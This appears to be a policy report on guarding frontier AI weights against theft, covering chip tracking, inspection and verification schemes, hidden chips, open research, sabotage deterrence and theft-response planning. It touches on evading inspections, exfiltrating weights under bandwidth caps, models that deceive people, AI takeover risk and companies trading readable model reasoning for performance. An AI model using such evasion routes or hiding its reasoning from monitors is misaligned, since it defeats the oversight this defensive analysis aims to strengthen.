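If governments knew where almost every AI chip was and what it was doing, a thief could run a stolen model only on chips it had hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas data centers can be hard to spot, and several small ones can train a model together.

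Governments would begin with a list of existing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes compiling it from sales records, owners' reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Future chips could also show their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

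A state might still run a stolen model in a declared data center and record the work as an approved model's. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could catch this by rerunning some of the recorded jobs on machines that both sides trust. If the stolen model did 1% of the jobs, a random sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The approved model's answers would differ from the recorded ones, but inspectors would have to allow for the small differences that can appear even when the same model repeats a job.

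Other checks target large training runs, which a thief does not need. For example, inspectors could restrict how fast data moves between groups of 128 chips. The groups could then not train a model together efficiently, but each could still run a finished one. A group of 128 H100s would have enough memory for four copies of the 5-trillion-weight model in *AI 2027*.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be harder for a thief to get around. It would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and just holding that model in memory takes 32 H100s. A thief would have to link clusters illegally or steal a smaller model.

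### Hidden chips

A thief would be better off using chips that inspectors do not know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total, twice the share that *AI 2040* expects inspectors to miss. The comparison is rough because inspectors under an agreement could search inside China. Epoch's figures also imply that China had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents in total, more than twice the estimate used in this report's earlier examples.

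Some smugglers already know how to fool an inspection. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who had sent servers to China. When they learned that inspectors were coming, they copied the smuggled servers' serial numbers onto other servers.

Even a small share of the world's chips could be a large number of chips. A comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post, quotes the *AI 2040* estimate that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. The commenter gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If a covert project used 6% of them to run the *AI 2027* model, it would have about 90,000 copies working as researchers.

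The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project training its own AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten. A stolen model would give the project a head start. It would still be slow compared with the legal projects, which together would have perhaps a hundred times as many chips, but it might not be slow by the standards of 2026.

The AI Futures Project replied that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips, it would use about 1.7 gigawatts, so the state would have to spread it over many sites. Someone might also report it. If 500 people knew and each had a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. But *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make large engineering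 projects much easier to keep secret, and a stolen model would supply such workers. If only 50 people had to know, the chance of a report would fall to 22%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Governments could start on these fairly soon, but a state could probably get around the technical checks until engineers solve a long list of problems.

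Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data center. They also report that the scenario gives something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Checks that depend on secure weights

Some verification plans work only if nobody steals the weights. If an agreement allows companies to run a powerful model only with filters that block weapons research, inspectors have to know about every running copy and confirm that each one has the filters. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centers, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from taking them. If the weights were stolen, inspectors who checked every copy they knew about would still learn nothing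 about the stolen one.

Counting chips does not depend on the weights in this way, but it becomes less useful once a model is dangerous merely to run, because a thief then needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control both training and running models, which would require more invasive inspections.

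### Publishing the methods

In *AI 2040*, developers lock up their weights but publish almost everything else. Under the scenario's supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies do their research at sites that American and Chinese auditors monitor. The weights, much of the training data and some settings stay in a database that no person can view directly. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning go into a second database, from which anyone can request information. Whatever leaves the site also goes into a free public archive, and outsiders can buy computing time to experiment on the latest models.

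If companies publish their methods, rivals have no reason to bribe employees for them. Publication also removes much of the reward for developing risky methods. In 2026, for instance, people can monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out in ordinary language. A model that reasoned in a form people could not read might perform better, so companies have a reason to try it before their competitors do. If they had to publish the method at once, they would give up a safety check for an advantage that every competitor would share.

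The supplement says that keeping methods secret from a state is extremely difficult, and recommends limiting how many new methods researchers develop. It gives very rough estimates of the share of progress that would leak to covert projects under three arrangements. The table applies these shares to four years of progress, at the historical pace of about threefold a year and at an invented slower pace of 1.3-fold a year. Each gain is the factor by which the computing power a covert project needs to train a given model would fall.

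| Arrangement | Share leaked | Gain if methods improve threefold a year | Gain if they improve 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 19 times | 2.0 times |
| Researchers can leave the site, but auditors filter the reports | 47% | 7.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Researchers live on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

On these figures, publishing research openly at the slower pace helps a covert project about as much as keeping nearly all research secret at the historical pace. Openness is therefore much safer if the limit on research works. Without that limit, a state that hid some chips before the deal would benefit most from reading everyone else's results.

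The plan could also make weights harder to protect. It caps the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte per second, which would let a 10-terabyte file out in 116 days, or in about a week with 16-fold compression. Astral Codex Ten describes a limit so low that copying the weights would take decades, but that would require much larger models or a tighter cap. A thief would face other obstacles, since users bid for the outgoing capacity and the public archive would hold a copy of everything the thief sent.

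### Objections to open research

Publication can give a covert project a new method before regulators have decided whether to ban it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Companies around the world notice, American and Chinese regulators disagree, and the American president and Xi Jinping argue until they agree on a ban. By then, a covert project could have been working on the idea for weeks.

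*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, warns that banned methods would also pile up over the years, and that a government that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. Chips would pile up too. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 under the plan, which could make an intelligence explosion about 600 times as fast. One that would have taken a year in 2030 might take less than a day in 2040.

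Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and letting methods improve slowly, though it is unsure whether this is the safer approach. It notes that governments could add chips later fairly easily but would find it very hard to destroy data centers that had become valuable. Limiting chips first would also leave less unused computing power for anyone who broke the deal, but it would make stolen methods more valuable. Developers could reduce this problem by favoring methods that work well only in large training runs, or by designing software that runs badly on the kinds of chips a covert project has.

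Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research itself, because if training methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A sudden advance could be worse, since it would give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed for training about sevenfold. They think inspectors could enforce a ban partly through interviews, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

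A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed limiting advanced research to people with security clearances, making it a serious crime to pass on the results, and having American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories. The commenter argued that free publication had driven most past progress, including the transformer, so ending it would slow the field. Another reader objected that both governments would know of any very efficient method and could secretly use it against each other. In another reply, a reader warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

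Even the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* predicts strong political resistance, because the leading companies and parts of the US government would oppose giving the companies' methods to competitors and China. Companies might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, since they would have to publish the results.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, missile strikes on data centers. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to stop states from trying.

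Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence by sabotage works only if each state takes superintelligence seriously, thinks its rivals do too, and expects them to risk a war to stop it. A government might fail to recognize a dangerous project or decide not to act. North Korea built nuclear weapons after judging, correctly, that nobody would do enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, or that a few months would matter much.

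Sabotage is even less suited to stopping a state that has stolen a model. A large training run is an obvious target, but the thief does not need one. The thief can also keep copies of the weights in several places, so an attack has to disable the chips. If the thief runs the model at hidden sites, its rivals may not know there is anything to attack.

Delaying a rival by a few months could still help a leader that has paused. In the earlier example, a theft at month 2 lets a half-speed rival reach the danger threshold at month 15 instead of month 21. If sabotage stopped the rival's work for three months, it would reach the threshold at month 18, and the leader would regain half of the six months lost to the theft. But the leader would have to expect retaliation, and a pause that depends on one secure data center would be vulnerable to it.

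*AI 2040* includes a more formal version called mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running.

A government planning to break this deal could copy its weights and methods out before the attack and rebuild elsewhere. The other country might also choose not to attack, since both would lose their data centers and much of the economy that depends on them. China would have a particular reason to hold back. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both countries lost their active data centers and had only their stored chips left, it would have only a tenth as much.

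*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas governments would need experts to agree that an AI project had become dangerous. Theft leaves even weaker signs, because the original weights stay in place. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval. This might make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of both economies.

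In reply to the critique, a member of the AI Futures Project said that even a loosely structured deal, with open research and the threat of destruction, would be better than the present situation. That may be true for violations the other side could see, but the threat would do little to stop a country from secretly running a stolen model on a few thousand undeclared chips.

### Preparing for a theft

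A leader can also decide in advance how it will respond to a theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national AI project have a geopolitics division, with detailed plans for responding to weight theft, threats of military action and an adversary's development of advanced AI, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. A company pausing on its own would have no such division, so it would need to agree with its government beforehand on who does what.

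The plan should state how much evidence would justify ending a pause. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a theft in a given month, and the leader's monitors would detect it 80% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 5% of months without one. After an alarm, the probability of a theft is

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

In the earlier example, the leader should keep pausing as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 60%. A single alarm would therefore justify an urgent investigation but not a restart. Managers are more likely to respond this way if they agreed on the threshold beforehand.

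The leader also has to decide whom to tell about a theft. Its government may be able to find out who has the weights. Other developers that are pausing need to know because the theft shortens their lead too. But the more people know, the more likely the thief is to learn how the leader detected the theft. One solution is to name a small group in advance and agree on a deadline for it to inform the others.

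If the leader has found signs that its model deceives people, it could sometimes be worth telling the thief, who is running the same model and probably does not know. The leader could share its test results and monitoring tools, as Greenblatt and his co-author suggest for a company that expects a competitor to overtake it. In the earlier example, the risk of an AI takeover is 70% if the rival overtakes the leader. If sharing safety work reduced this to 55%, the leader should keep pausing until the chance of being overtaken reaches 86%, instead of 60%.

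The rival might reject the results as a trick to slow it down, and some safety tools would also help it build stronger models. Theft could also become more attractive if others expected the same help. The leader could start by sharing material that carries little of this risk, such as examples of the model's deceptive behavior that the rival can reproduce on its own copy.

A company can limit the harm from theft by pausing before it builds its most dangerous model. In the same example, the leader pauses six months of full-speed work short of the danger threshold. If it paused three months earlier, a half-speed rival that stole the weights would reach the threshold at month 21 instead of month 15, but the leader would have weaker AI help for its safety research. A company that doubts its security may decide the delay is worth that loss, especially if people's ability to check the work is what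 limits the research.

### Secrecy and oversight

Measures that keep spies away from a model also keep inspectors and outside critics away. In the most secretive arrangement in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, so little information leaves the site that governments and the public would have to trust the auditors inside. Even reports are a risk, since someone could hide pieces of the weights in them. A small group working in such secrecy might miss a mistake in the safety research that outsiders would have noticed.

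Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections to check compliance with their agreement could leak sensitive information. Inspectors from a rival state will presumably report what they learn, so the host has to limit what they can see or take away. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the goal of verification as letting governments confirm developers' claims about things like safety tests and computing power without compromising security or proprietary information.

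Verification is difficult because neither country trusts the other's equipment. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a proposal called the Glass Perimeter, which does not require a chip that both countries trust. An optical splitter divides the light in a data cable so that each country can use its own machines to examine the traffic. The two countries would still have to agree on which traffic the inspectors may read, since anything that reveals how the model works could help a rival.

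Monitoring for stolen models could also threaten the public's privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that taps in nearly every data center would let governments read most of what people and businesses ask AI to do. The scenario guarantees unrecorded use on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of computing went unrecorded, although inspectors would then have fewer records to search for signs of a stolen model.

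Keeping weights secret interferes less with oversight than keeping methods secret. Inspectors can test a model, and critics can study its behavior, without having a copy of the weights, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a training method is safe without learning how it works. A company could therefore guard its weights as strictly as possible and still give outsiders enough information about its methods to check its safety claims. Disclosing this information would hurt a company more if it paused alone than if it paused under an agreement, because its competitors could use whatever it disclosed.

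### Whether strong security encourages racing

Strong security protects a lead, which the leader could use to pause for safety work or to try to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. If every advance leaked within weeks, a company would gain less from racing, much as it would under the open research in *AI 2040*.

Scher and Thiergart describe a hopeful case in which the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very secure weights. It could then regulate its own companies without fearing that someone else would overtake them, at least in the short term, and it might not need a treaty. But the same security would let the United States race without a treaty, and China might respond by racing harder.

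In the earlier example, a full pause brings the risk of an AI takeover down to 20%, while an immediate handoff carries a 50% risk. Suppose weak security leads to a 40% risk, because leaks discourage racing but also rule out a long pause. Strong security is then better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will use its lead to pause. If weak security instead leads to a 60% risk, because thieves race ahead with stolen models, strong security is better whatever the leader does.

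For weights, the higher figure seems more plausible. A theft helps only those willing and able to steal, and it gives them a finished model without the leader's precautions. The leader may not know about the theft, in which case the theft cannot discourage the leader from racing. Leaked methods spread more widely and take longer to use, so they are more likely to reduce the reward for racing. Even then, a leader with many more chips than its rivals would keep much of its advantage.

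Governments could address the risk of racing by attaching conditions to the security help they give companies. Before having intelligence agencies test a company's defenses or giving it public money for an SL5 data center, they could require a binding commitment to pause at an agreed level of capability and let inspectors confirm the pause.
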